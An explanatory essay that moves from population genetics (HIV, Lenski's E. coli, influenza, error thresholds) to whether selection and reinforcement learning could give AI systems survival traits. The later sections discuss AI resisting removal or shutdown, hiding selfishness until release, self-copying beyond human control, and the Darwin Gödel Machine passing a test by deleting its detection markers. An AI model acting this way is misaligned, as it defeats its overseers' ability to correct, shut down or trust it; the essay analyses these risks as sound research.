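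Pennings, Kryazhimskiy and Wakeley (2014), in *Loss and Recovery of Genetic Diversity in Adapting Populations of HIV*, measured the supply of resistance mutations more directly. At position 103 of the virus's copying enzyme, either of two one-letter changes produces the same resistant protein. If both versions appear in one patient, the mutation must have arisen at least twice. Geneticists call a spread from more than one origin a soft sweep, and a spread from a single origin a hard sweep. Of 17 patients in whom this resistance took over, seven had both versions and ten had only one. Finding both versions in some patients and only one in others means that the mutation arises about once per generation.

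From this, Rouzine, Coffin and Weinberger (2014), in *Fifteen Years Later*, estimate an effective population size of about 150,000, compared with an actual population of 100 million or more. They regard this as a lower limit because the patients were also taking other drugs, which may have confined the virus to fewer cells or required further mutations. The infected population also shrinks about a hundredfold after treatment begins, and some of the resistance mutations may have arisen only then.

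Even the low estimate explains why single drugs failed, because a population of that size still produces each one-letter change about once per generation. The choice of estimate matters more for drug combinations. With 150,000 infected cells, only about one patient in 400 would already have a virus with two particular resistance mutations. With 100 million, every patient would have about two such viruses.

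HIV's history within each patient helps explain the much lower estimate of 1,000. Perelson and Ribeiro note that about 80 percent of sexually transmitted infections start from a single virus, so most new infections begin with almost no diversity. Estimates based on diversity reflect this bottleneck and every later sweep. How soon resistance appears depends more on the number of infected cells a few months after infection.

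The effective size also depends on the treatment. Feder, Rhee and colleagues (2016) compared virus sequences from 6,717 patients in *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps*. Under weak treatments, resistance mutations hardly reduced the virus's genetic diversity, as expected if they arose many times. Under more effective treatments, each additional mutation was associated with a clear loss of diversity, as expected if a single rare mutant had spread. After a year, the virus was still under control in 5 percent of patients who took only zidovudine and in all patients on the best combination. A later *Correction* addressed an error in 140 of the sequences and left the conclusions essentially unchanged.

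When more mutations can produce a trait, HIV can draw on far more mutants. Romero, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Haplotype and diversity signatures of ultra-soft selective sweeps in HIV-1*, studied ten people whose virus escaped an antibody treatment. In each person, between 4 and 13 different protein changes allowed escape, and in eight of the ten, the escape mutations had probably arisen in at least 20 different genetic backgrounds. The virus kept almost all its genetic diversity as it adapted.

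### Lenski's experiment and the use of citrate

Bacteria copy their genomes far more accurately than HIV does. In *E. coli*, a given letter changes about twice in 10 billion copies, about 100,000 times less often than in HIV. A culture of a billion cells therefore produces a new mutation at any given letter about once every five generations, and a particular change to that letter about once every 15. The genome has about 4.6 million letters, so the culture produces nearly a million new mutations per generation. Two particular changes would arise in the same cell division only about once in 200 billion generations.

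Richard Lenski has followed such populations since February 1988, when he started 12 cultures from one strain of *E. coli* and gave each a small amount of glucose. *From Here to Eternity* (Fox and Lenski, 2015) describes how his laboratory transfers 1 percent of each culture to a fresh flask every day. The cells must then multiply a hundredfold to restore their numbers, which takes about 6.6 doublings. Every 75 days, or 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample that they can revive later. The experiment had passed 68,000 generations by 2019, according to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, and daily transfers add more than 2,400 a year. The bacteria were still adapting after more than 60,000 generations in a constant environment.

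The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the 12 populations produced cells that could feed on it. By then, each population had grown to several hundred million cells every day for about 13 years. Every letter of the genome had therefore mutated several hundred times in each flask, although most mutants disappeared at the next transfer or through clonal interference. If one ordinary single-letter change had been enough, other populations should have acquired the ability much sooner.

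In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the ability to use citrate depended on one extremely rare mutation, which could happen at any time, or on earlier mutations that made the final step possible. They revived frozen cells from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Citrate users arose repeatedly from cells frozen after about generation 20,000, but never from older cells or from the original strain. Something in the population's history had therefore made the final step more likely. Genome sequencing later identified that step as the duplication of a stretch of DNA, which placed a citrate transporter gene next to a control region that is active when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew poorly on citrate, and further mutations improved them.

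The example fits the theory of adaptations that need several mutations, though it is not certain that all the earlier mutations were neutral or harmful when they arose. If some improved growth on glucose, selection would have spread them, and the path to using citrate would not have crossed a fitness valley at that point.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute that the ability to use citrate depends on a rare history. They accept that no further citrate users arose in the experiment during another 20 years. But in 2016 they and Dustin Van Hofwegen had obtained citrate users within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for the ability directly, so *E. coli* doesn't always need thousands of generations of preparation. The replays still show that the preparation mattered under Lenski's conditions, where glucose arrives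 daily and a weak citrate user gains little. Both findings are compatible with the time this trait takes to evolve depending on how much its first, weak version helps the bacteria in their environment.

Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that cells that could use citrate coexisted with cells that could not for more than 10,000 generations before the second type died out. The second type had survived on glucose and on substances that the citrate users released.

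### Genes from other bacteria

Bacteria can also acquire a complete adaptation from another cell. Many carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that pass between cells, sometimes of different species. A single plasmid can carry resistance to several antibiotics, so a cell can gain all of it in one transfer.

Bacteria can acquire resistance to the antibiotic vancomycin from other bacteria instead of evolving it through their own mutations. Vancomycin binds to the building blocks of the bacterial cell wall. One form of resistance replaces part of each building block, which requires one enzyme to make a substitute part, another to attach it, and a third to remove the normal version. A cell with only one of these enzymes gains little, so the genes would be hard to evolve from nothing in one patient. In 2002 doctors in the United States found a strain of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of hospital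 infections, that had obtained the whole set of genes from another bacterium.

When a population gains an adaptation through gene transfer, the waiting time depends on contact with a carrier, not on the population's own mutation rates and fitness valleys. Another lineage still had to evolve the genes. Transfer happens regardless of what the recipient needs, but the genes have already undergone selection in the donor's ancestors, so they are much more likely to do something useful than a random stretch of DNA of the same length.

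Recombination within a species can break up a useful combination, as it does in the models of valley crossing. This mostly doesn't happen to genes close together on one plasmid, because they are passed on as a unit.

### Influenza and the bottleneck between hosts

The size of an influenza population can be a misleading guide to how fast it adapts. Perelson, Rong and Hayden (2012), in *Combination Antiviral Therapy for Influenza*, estimate that one uncomplicated infection generates every possible single mutant and a sizeable fraction of all double mutants. A virus that escapes existing immunity should therefore arise in almost every patient, but almost none of these variants reaches another person.

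McCrone, Woods and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic processes constrain the within and between host evolution of influenza virus*, sequenced viruses from 200 people with natural infections. Within each person, variants came and went largely as expected from drift, with little sign that selection favoured changes in the parts of the virus that antibodies recognise. The researchers also identified 43 pairs in which one person had infected the other, and compared the viruses in each pair. *The impact of viral and host factors*, published in 2026, studied more than 50 possible transmission pairs in households and estimated that about one virus particle founded each new infection. Age, vaccination and the type of influenza made no detectable difference.

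Other estimates are slightly higher. *Influenza A virus undergoes compartmentalized replication in vivo dominated by stochastic bottlenecks* cites a range of two to six genomes for transmission through the air. It also finds further bottlenecks inside the body, as the virus moves from the nose and throat into separate parts of the lungs. In *Inferring Transmission Bottleneck Size from Viral Sequence Data*, Ghafari, Lumby and colleagues (2020) reanalysed earlier data with a new method and largely confirmed that the bottleneck is small.

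Suppose a useful mutant makes up one in a million viruses early in an infection and has a 10 percent advantage per generation. Over 15 generations, or about five days, it grows about 4.5-fold relative to the others. If one random particle starts the next infection, the chance that it is the mutant is about one in 220,000. Having a billion viruses in the first patient does not improve these odds, because only one is passed on.

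Influenza nevertheless evades immunity every few years because it infects so many people. With a billion infections a year, each leading to one more, a one in 220,000 chance that a new infection starts with the mutant still produces about 4,500 such infections. All the viruses in those people then carry the mutation, and selection can act on differences in how well infections spread from person to person. For this kind of adaptation, the number of infected people is a better guide to population size than the number of viruses.

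### Long infections with SARS-CoV-2

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, usually accumulates about two mutations a month as it passes from person to person. Several major variants appeared with many more mutations than this rate would predict. Omicron, first reported in November 2021, had more than 30 changes in the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells and which many antibodies recognise.

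Many virologists suspect that such variants evolve in people whose weakened immune systems cannot clear the virus for months. A long infection gives a large viral population many generations without a transmission bottleneck. The intermediate types only need to survive in one body, so a combination of mutations that would have to cross a fitness valley if each step had to spread between people may face no valley within a single patient. An immune response too weak to eliminate the virus can also favour mutations that escape some antibodies.

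Several of the same spike mutations have appeared in both long infections and widespread variants, which supports this explanation. Omicron's origin remains uncertain because nobody has identified the infection in which it evolved. It may instead have evolved in animals or spread for months in places with little sequencing.

### The error threshold

A higher mutation rate does not necessarily speed up adaptation, even when mutation supply is what limits it. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and above some rate they arise faster than selection can remove them.

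The chemist Manfred Eigen calculated such a limit in 1971. Suppose the fittest genome leaves σ times as many copies as the average of the others. It has L letters, and each is copied wrongly with probability u. A copy has no errors with probability of about e^(−uL), so the fittest genome maintains itself only if

σe^(−uL) > 1, or L < ln(σ)/u.

Above this length, called the error threshold, mutation removes copies of the fittest genome faster than selection can replace them. The population spreads over many different sequences and loses the information in the original genome.

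HIV's genome has about 10,000 letters and is copied with three errors per 100,000 letters, so each copy has an average of 0.3 errors. At that rate, the fittest sequence needs to leave only 1.35 times as many copies as the rest to persist. If the error rate were ten times as high, it would need to leave 20 times as many. A tenfold increase in mutation supply could therefore make the virus lose adaptations it already has. This threshold also makes the origin of life hard to explain, because accurate copying needs complex machinery, but a genome can't be long enough to encode that machinery without accurate copying.

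Eigen's simplest model assumes an infinitely large population in which all sequences except the fittest do equally well. Real genomes contain many letters that can change without harm, which raises the mutation rate they can tolerate. A population can also lose its fittest sequence without going extinct. Early in an HIV infection, each infected cell infects about eight others. If lethal mutations occur independently, the population can grow as long as more than one genome in eight escapes them, which allows an average of up to ln(8), or about 2.1, lethal mutations per copy.

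Human cells defend themselves against HIV by mutating its DNA. *Extremely High Mutation Rate of HIV-1 In Vivo* (Cuevas, Geller and colleagues, 2015) reports about four mutations per 1,000 letters in viral DNA from patients' blood cells, or about 40 per genome. Human DNA-editing enzymes caused 98 percent of them, and HIV's own copying errors the other 2 percent. Virus particles in the blood had 44 times fewer mutations, which indicates that many of the genomes in cells were too damaged to produce new viruses. The COVID-19 drug molnupiravir works similarly, by causing errors when the virus copies its genome.

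### Muller's ratchet and mutational meltdown

A small population can deteriorate at mutation rates below Eigen's threshold. Hermann Muller pointed out in 1964 that an asexual lineage cannot easily lose harmful mutations. If chance eliminates all the individuals with the fewest harmful mutations, the next-best group becomes the best. Geneticists call this process Muller's ratchet because the loss is hard to reverse.

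Let U be the rate of harmful mutations per genome and δ the disadvantage of each one. The number of individuals with no harmful mutations settles at about

Ne^(−U/δ).

In a population of a million, with U = 0.1 harmful mutations per genome per generation and each mutation reducing fitness by δ = 0.01, about 45 individuals carry no harmful mutations, and drift can eventually eliminate them. If the mutation rate doubles, the expected number falls to 0.002, so the mutation-free group disappears almost at once. Stronger selection against each mutation slows this process, known as Muller's ratchet, and recombination can stop it by producing offspring with fewer harmful mutations than either parent.

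In 1990, Lin Chao reported that a virus that infects bacteria lost fitness when he repeatedly restarted populations from a single particle. These bottlenecks let harmful mutations spread by chance, even though each population grew large again before the next transfer.

As harmful mutations accumulate, individuals may leave too few surviving offspring to replace themselves. The population then shrinks, which strengthens drift, so further harmful mutations accumulate faster. Michael Lynch and colleagues called this feedback mutational meltdown in the 1990s. It ends in extinction unless something restores the population's fitness, such as recombination or enough useful mutations.

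### Mutators and the drift barrier

High mutation rates can still spread for a while. Some bacteria, called mutators, have defective DNA repair and may mutate a hundred times as fast as normal. A mutator cell is more likely to acquire a useful mutation, and without recombination the defect stays attached to that mutation and spreads with it. Mutators took over in about half of Lenski's 12 populations.

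An *E. coli* genome normally acquires about one mutation per 1,000 copies. In a mutator, a hundredfold increase raises this to one in ten. If a fifth of those mutations are harmful, about 2 percent of the offspring acquire new damage each generation. Large improvements can outweigh this damage while they remain available, but the damage continues after they become rare, and selection then favours more accurate copying again. In one of Lenski's mutator populations, later mutations partly restored accuracy. A mutator also gains less in a large population, where clonal interference already eliminates most useful mutations.

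The drift barrier limits how accurate copying can become. In an asexual species, a variant that lowers the rate of harmful mutations gains an advantage about equal to the reduction. If one genome in 5,000 acquires a harmful mutation each generation, a variant that halves that rate gains an advantage of one in 10,000, and selection can favour it only if the effective population size is above about 10,000.

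Lynch's theory therefore predicts lower mutation rates in species with larger effective populations, and comparisons between species broadly agree. The human rate is about 10⁻⁸ per letter per generation, about 50 times the rate in *E. coli*. But the simple calculation implies that bacteria could copy their DNA much more accurately than they do, so the barrier probably isn't the whole explanation. Accurate copying also takes time and energy. RNA viruses are the clearest exception, since they have enormous populations but copy their genomes inaccurately. Their genomes are short enough to tolerate a high error rate, and they may benefit more from fast copying than from accurate copying.

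*E. coli*'s lower mutation rate per DNA letter offsets part of the advantage of its large population. If the effective population size is 10,000 for humans and 100 million for *E. coli*, the bacterial population is 10,000 times as large but produces only about 200 times as many mutations at a given letter per generation. Much of the bacteria's remaining advantage in calendar time comes from their short generations, which can last less than an hour, compared with about 25 years in humans.

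## The argument that selection will give AI systems survival traits, premise by premise

Short generations also play a part in the argument that natural selection will shape AI systems. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks set out this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects competing companies to copy and keep some systems rather than others, and the surviving systems to be increasingly selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies "selfish" to any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. A system that helps engineers build more intelligent but less understandable successors counts as selfish, whether or not it has desires.

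The argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems differ from one another, and later systems inherit the differences.
2. Developers, users or the systems themselves copy or keep some variants more than others.
3. In many settings, traits such as resisting removal make a variant more likely to be copied or kept.
4. There are enough variants and enough generations for such traits to arise and spread.
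5. No stronger deliberate selection works against these traits.

Hendrycks argues that competing AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But a population that needs a trillion generations to cross a fitness valley also meets them, as do dogs that people breed for obedience. Showing that natural selection applies to AI systems therefore does not establish which traits it would favour or how long they would take to appear.

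Later work uses parts of the same reasoning. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists selection pressures among seven risk factors for groups of interacting AI systems. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) states the conditions more explicitly. Its experiments use a small language model trained on translations of books such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The paper proves that a model can reach the lowest possible prediction error only if it distinguishes between any two situations that call for different predictions in its training texts. This follows from the training goal alone. Competition between lineages of models pushes in the same direction only under further assumptions about heredity, variation and selection. In this theory, accurate representation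 is the trait that spreads, so the result gives little evidence about self-preservation.

### Heritable variation between AI models

*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (Kruijssen, 2026) argues that modern AI systems do not naturally have heritable variation. Many are single models that produce no offspring, and models that train on the same data for the same goal tend to become alike. Kruijssen proposes deliberately adding random mutations to the models' parameters. In a constant environment, these mutations cannot be expected to improve a fully trained model and usually make it worse. But when the environment changes unpredictably, a mutant may happen to suit the new conditions. In simulations, the best model was a mutant after about 80 percent of such changes.

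The simulations used simple linear prediction problems, so they are weak evidence about large language models. Kruijssen's point about convergence is more general, but it applies mainly to models with the same data and the same goal. Developers choose different data and designs, and often build a new model from an earlier one. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* argues that every new model adds to the variation that selection can act on. AI models therefore vary in heritable ways, but how much they vary is an open question.

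In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich point out that Hendrycks does not specify where the mutations would come from. They could be copying errors or changes that designers make on purpose, and they could be small or large. Hendrycks expects very fast evolution partly because computers can copy software quickly, but exact copies add no variation, so a million running copies of one model are still one heritable variant. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which reproduce without any source of mutation.

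They also argue that selection weakens when companies borrow improvements from one another, because the lines of descent mix. Bacteria adapt faster when they transfer resistance genes to one another, which suggests that this conclusion is too broad. Borrowing makes it harder for one company's models to replace all others through a single advantage, but a trait that companies can copy on its own may spread faster.

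### Domestication as opposing selection

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that people decide which AI systems reproduce. They compare AI development to domestication, which biologists commonly define by human control over an animal's breeding. In the wild, an instinct for self-preservation helps almost any animal leave more descendants. Dog breeders, however, have often favoured meekness and obedience, and people may kill a dog that attacks them or keep it from breeding. Similarly, OpenAI's staff decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

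Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich agree that both kinds of selection satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will be selfish depends on selection being blind. The same trait can have a positive selection coefficient when nobody controls copying and a negative one when developers remove systems that show it.

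Suppose resisting removal would raise a variant's rate of copying by 5 percent, but screening lowers it by 15 percent, leaving a net disadvantage of about 10 percent. Under Kimura's formula, a single variant with that disadvantage takes over a population of 100 variants about once in two billion cases. In a population of ten, it does so in about 3.5 percent of cases, roughly a third as often as a neutral variant. A small population therefore weakens selection against survival traits as well as selection for them. Developers can avoid this problem by withdrawing a model outright as soon as they detect the trait.

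Domestication does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich mention fighting dogs and military AI, where people may select for aggression. They also discuss a system that understands what its developers want and hides its selfishness until after release. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. For deception to evolve by natural selection, it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

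This reply counters the claim that blind selection would create selfishness from nothing. It is weaker if selfish behaviour first appears for another reason, such as a badly chosen training goal. Screening could then remove systems that show the behaviour often and leave those that show it rarely. Natural selection would be needed only for the better-hidden versions to spread.

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They agree that selection could favour dangerous traits if AI systems had "gone feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their own successors, in which case their evolution would still not be blind.

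### The 2026 dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published a paper in *PNAS* about "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they argue that such systems may soon emerge from current trends. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment. In an announcement from HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network where one of them works, they call for absolute, centralised human control over how AI systems reproduce.

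In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with blind selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe current methods that he classes as domesticated evolution, because people set the tests and control reproduction at each stage. In a later *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), he agrees with the three that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thinks they overstate how close it is.

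Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeding can also go wrong. As systems become more complex, developers must judge them by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, 100,000 independent trials have a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a million trials. This is a good reason to doubt that deliberate selection removes every dangerous trait. However, a behaviour that rare usually has little effect on how often a system is copied, so natural selection would hardly favour it. The exception is a behaviour that appears only when it matters most, such as during an attempt to shut the system down.

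Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments are relevant to whether AI systems could escape human control over copying, but they do not show that the copies would differ in heritable ways or that enough generations would follow for selection to improve them.

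The two sides disagree mostly about how near the danger is and how much uncertainty justifies regulation. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a threat of severe harm can justify action before the evidence is certain. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have measurable thresholds for deciding when a group of AI systems can evolve enough to need controls. Some of the quantities to measure could come from population genetics, such as the number of distinct variants, how often relevant changes arise and the number of rounds of copying.

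### Directed variation and the speed of adaptation

All these estimates change if AI systems do not have to wait for random mutations. HUN-REN's announcement says that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve by design. According to the news site Stuff, the same *PNAS* paper suggests that a language model could predict which functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find and add the code for them.

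Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare blind selection with two forms of directed variation. In their mathematical model, each individual chooses one of two actions, a or b. Conditions then favour one action for everybody, and only those who chose it reproduce. If a lineage chooses a with probability f, and conditions favour a with probability p, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

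ln(m) + p ln(f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

where m is the number of offspring of a successful individual. Growth is highest when f equals p. A lineage that always chose the likelier action would die out the first time conditions favoured the other one. The growth that a lineage loses by using f instead of p is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Lo and Zhao then suppose that p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the others still have the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt.

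In Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed, so adaptation depends on the better-adapted lineage spreading. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned, so the less-adapted lineage closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each generation, here 10 percent. In agent-directed evolution, an agent in that lineage also tries one or more variants of its behaviour before it learns. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, here up to half, and an external evaluator picks the best. Lo and Zhao treat a generation as one cycle of improving a model or agent.

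The table gives the average number of generations, across 200,000 simulations, until the population's growth loss falls to a given share of its initial value.

| Mechanism | 10 percent of the loss remains | 1 percent remains | 0.1 percent remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

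Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better lineage starts out rare. If its initial share is q₀ and its growth advantage is Δ, it needs about ln(1/q₀)/Δ generations to become common. With Δ = 0.081, as in this example, that is about 114 generations. The delay grows without limit as q₀ approaches zero, but it grows slowly, and a lineage that starts at one in a billion needs about 256 generations. With inherited learning, the average time stays below a fixed limit however rare the better lineage is, and the population can adapt even if no individual has the best behaviour at the start.

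In this example, learning must close more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation for the Lamarckian population to adapt faster than the Darwinian one in the long run. If learning closes only 1 percent, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to remove 99 percent of the loss, compared with 145 for the Darwinian one. Slow learning delays adaptation because it reduces the better lineage's advantage before that lineage has spread. Adding search to inherited learning always increases the long-run speed of adaptation.

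Lo and Zhao's Darwinian population contains the best type from the start, because their model leaves out mutation. The delay they calculate is therefore only the time a variant takes to spread. In small populations, that is far shorter than the wait for a useful mutation. If no individual has the useful variant, directed variation can save far more time than Lo and Zhao's table shows.

The wait for a given change is inversely proportional to the mutation rate U. If a blind process produces the change once in a billion attempts and an engineer or a model produces it once in a hundred, the wait becomes ten million times shorter for the same population and selection coefficient. Directed variation can also avoid a fitness valley, because an engineer can change two parts of a program together without releasing a version in which only one has changed.

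The number of variants then matters much less. In Lo and Zhao's most favourable case, where a single variant can come arbitrarily close to the best behaviour, the gain from trying n variants is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n,

which grows roughly as the logarithm of n. Going from ten variants to 100 increases this gain only about 1.8 times. On harder problems, where each variant can close only part of the gap, the gain has a fixed upper limit. In the example from the table, raising the number of variants from ten to twenty shortens the time to remove 99 percent of the loss only from 3.9 to about 3.7 generations.

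### Search towards the wrong target

These speeds depend on the assumption that every attempt moves in the right direction. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour. The agent then approaches the evaluator's target as fast as it would have approached the correct one, and its measured performance improves throughout. More variants make it arrive sooner but do not reduce the remaining error.

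Natural selection can still correct the population, because the better-adapted lineage still reproduces faster. The correction is slow if the evaluator is only slightly wrong. Suppose the best behaviour is f = 0.6 but the evaluator rewards f = 0.55. The agent settles near 0.55 within a few generations, after which the better lineage has an advantage of only about 0.5 percent per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage needs about 1,800 generations to become common. If no lineage has the best behaviour, selection cannot correct the error.

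This model assumes that the behaviour that reproduces fastest is also the one people intended, so it leaves out the case that worries Hendrycks, in which the two differ. If AI systems that resist removal are copied more often, natural selection will not correct a bad evaluator and may make the problem worse.

Search can exploit its evaluator, as happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that modifies its own code and keeps versions that score well. Lo and Zhao describe one version that got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools. It removed the markers that the test used to detect such claims, without solving the underlying problem.

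### Where a directed trait comes from

Directed variation makes it more plausible that AI systems could acquire survival traits quickly, but it changes the explanation. If training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and shutdown would prevent it from finishing, training may make the agent avoid shutdown. This can happen with a single model, without other variants that are copied at different rates. The trait comes from the reward and the tasks, just as the Darwin Gödel Machine's perfect score came from a weakness in its test.

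Boudry and Friederich distinguish the argument about natural selection from instrumental convergence, which predicts that advanced systems will tend to preserve themselves and gather resources because doing so helps with almost any goal. If a model proposes changes to its own code in order to survive, its existing goal explains the direction of those changes. Natural selection may help the resulting trait spread, but it did not supply the goal. To assess both instrumental convergence and this kind of self-modification, we need to know what the training rewards and what the model is trying to do. Counting variants and generations tells us little about either.

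Variation can be directed towards one trait and blind to another. Suppose a company trains several versions of a coding agent to keep working when they meet obstacles, and some become harder to interrupt as a side effect. If almost every version resists interruption, the training explains the trait and selection has little variation to act on. If only a few versions resist it and they stay in use longer, blind selection can favour them. The mutation supply is then the number of new versions per generation that differ in this way, and the waiting times for blind selection apply again.

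## Does training supply the variation?

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. They then fine-tune it on narrower tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the attempts that score well become more likely. Both stages change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and later versions inherit the changed parameters.

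### Gradient descent does not wait for a mutation

The standard method of changing parameters is gradient descent. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, give its basic rule. At each step, every parameter α becomes

α − γ dC/dα.

C is the cost, which measures the model's average error on the training examples, and γ is a small number that sets the step size. The derivative dC/dα is the rate at which the cost changes as the parameter α increases slightly. An algorithm calculates the derivatives for all the parameters together, so each step moves the whole model in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

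A small random step reduces the error much less than a gradient step of the same length. In a model with d parameters, a random direction typically overlaps with the gradient by only about 1/√d, and half of all random directions increase the error. With a billion parameters, a small random step that helps typically reduces the error by about 1/32,000 as much as the gradient step. Keeping the best of a million random steps raises this to about 1/6,500.

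Gradient descent also works on one model instead of a population, so a useful change cannot disappear the way a mutation does when its only carrier leaves no offspring. Improvements to different parameters do not compete as they do in clonal interference, because the same step includes them all.

Erden and Faltings nevertheless see a close resemblance between machine learning and the Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined natural selection with genetics. Both involve gradual movement across a landscape towards a nearby optimum. They also share a weakness, since gradient descent follows the local slope and can stop at a point that no small step improves. Erden and Faltings think this is partly why neural networks need so many parameters, which give training more ways around such points. But the two processes get their changes from completely different sources, and waiting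 times depend on the source.

Training shares one limit with natural selection. The gradient depends only on what the loss function measures, so training does not directly favor a trait that makes no difference to the error on any training example, however useful it would be after release. A trait may also disappear once it stops affecting the loss. Erden and Faltings describe how a network that trains only on a new task loses its ability at earlier ones, because the new loss does not measure performance on them.

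### Rollouts as the mutation supply

In supervised fine-tuning, developers provide the right answer, and training makes it more likely even if the model would never have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model must produce a behaviour in one of its attempts, called rollouts, before a reward can reinforce it. The mutation supply is therefore the number of rollouts multiplied by p, the probability that a given rollout contains the behaviour.

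A model with a single parameter θ, which produces the behaviour with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), shows how much this matters. Supervised training on the behaviour increases ln(p), whose gradient is 1 − p, or nearly 1 when the behaviour is rare. If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise, the average gradient is p(1 − p), because the model learns from the behaviour only when it samples it. For p = 10⁻⁶, the average gradient is a million times smaller than in supervised training.

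Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, tested this difference by training an adapter, a small set of parameters attached to a fixed model, on records with secret numbers planted in some of the answers. Supervised training stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent of that in eight-digit ones. They also used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO stored none of the secrets because the model rarely or never guessed them.

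Published training runs use millions of rollouts. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes runs of 1,000 steps with 256 questions per step and 16 attempts at each, or about 4.1 million rollouts. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that training DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning used 5.3 million. Ten million rollouts is therefore realistic for a large run.

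If one rollout in a million contains a certain behaviour, ten million rollouts will contain it about ten times, and the chance that it never occurs is about one in 22,000. If the reward instead requires two independent steps in the same rollout, each with a one-in-a-million chance, the expected number of occurrences is 10⁷ × 10⁻¹², or 0.00001, so only about one training run of this size in 100,000 would sample both steps together.

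These ten million rollouts are not ten million heritable variants. At any moment they all come from the same model, or from very recent versions of it, and a rollout affects later ones only through its effect on the parameters. One success may not be enough. Suppose each success multiplies the behaviour's probability by 1 + a and nothing else affects it. With B rollouts per step, the first success takes about 1/(Bp) steps, and each further one takes less time by a factor of 1 + a. The total time until the behaviour becomes common is about

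(1 + a)/(Bpa) steps.

For small a, this is close to 1/(Bpa), the same form as the wait of 1/(NUs) for a useful mutation, but for a different reason, because successes add up here while most useful mutations disappear. With 4,096 rollouts per step, p = 10⁻⁶ and a = 0.1, the behaviour takes about 2,700 steps to become common, slightly longer than a run of ten million rollouts. If each success doubles the probability, it takes about 490 steps.

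Developers can also give rare successes more weight. One rule in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by that average. A single success among 16 attempts therefore counts 15 times as much as a success in a group where half the attempts succeed. The extra weight corresponds to a larger selection coefficient, but it cannot help when all 16 attempts fail.

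### Is there anything like tunnelling?

Stochastic tunnelling depends on the descendants of the first mutant, any of which can acquire the second mutation. Reinforcement learning normally has no such lineage. A rollout that contains only the first step earns no reward, so it does not make that step more likely in the next rollout.

The closest equivalent occurs within a single rollout. Suppose an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a web browser) changes a computer setting, and the change lasts until the rollout ends. If the agent then takes 1,000 more actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of completing the behaviour, both steps are about 1,000 times as likely to occur as they would be if the agent took only one more action.

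| What earns the reward | Chance per rollout | Expected occurrences in 10⁷ rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 10⁻⁶ | 10 |
| Two steps, with one chance at each | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 |
| Two steps, with 1,000 chances at the second after the first | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |

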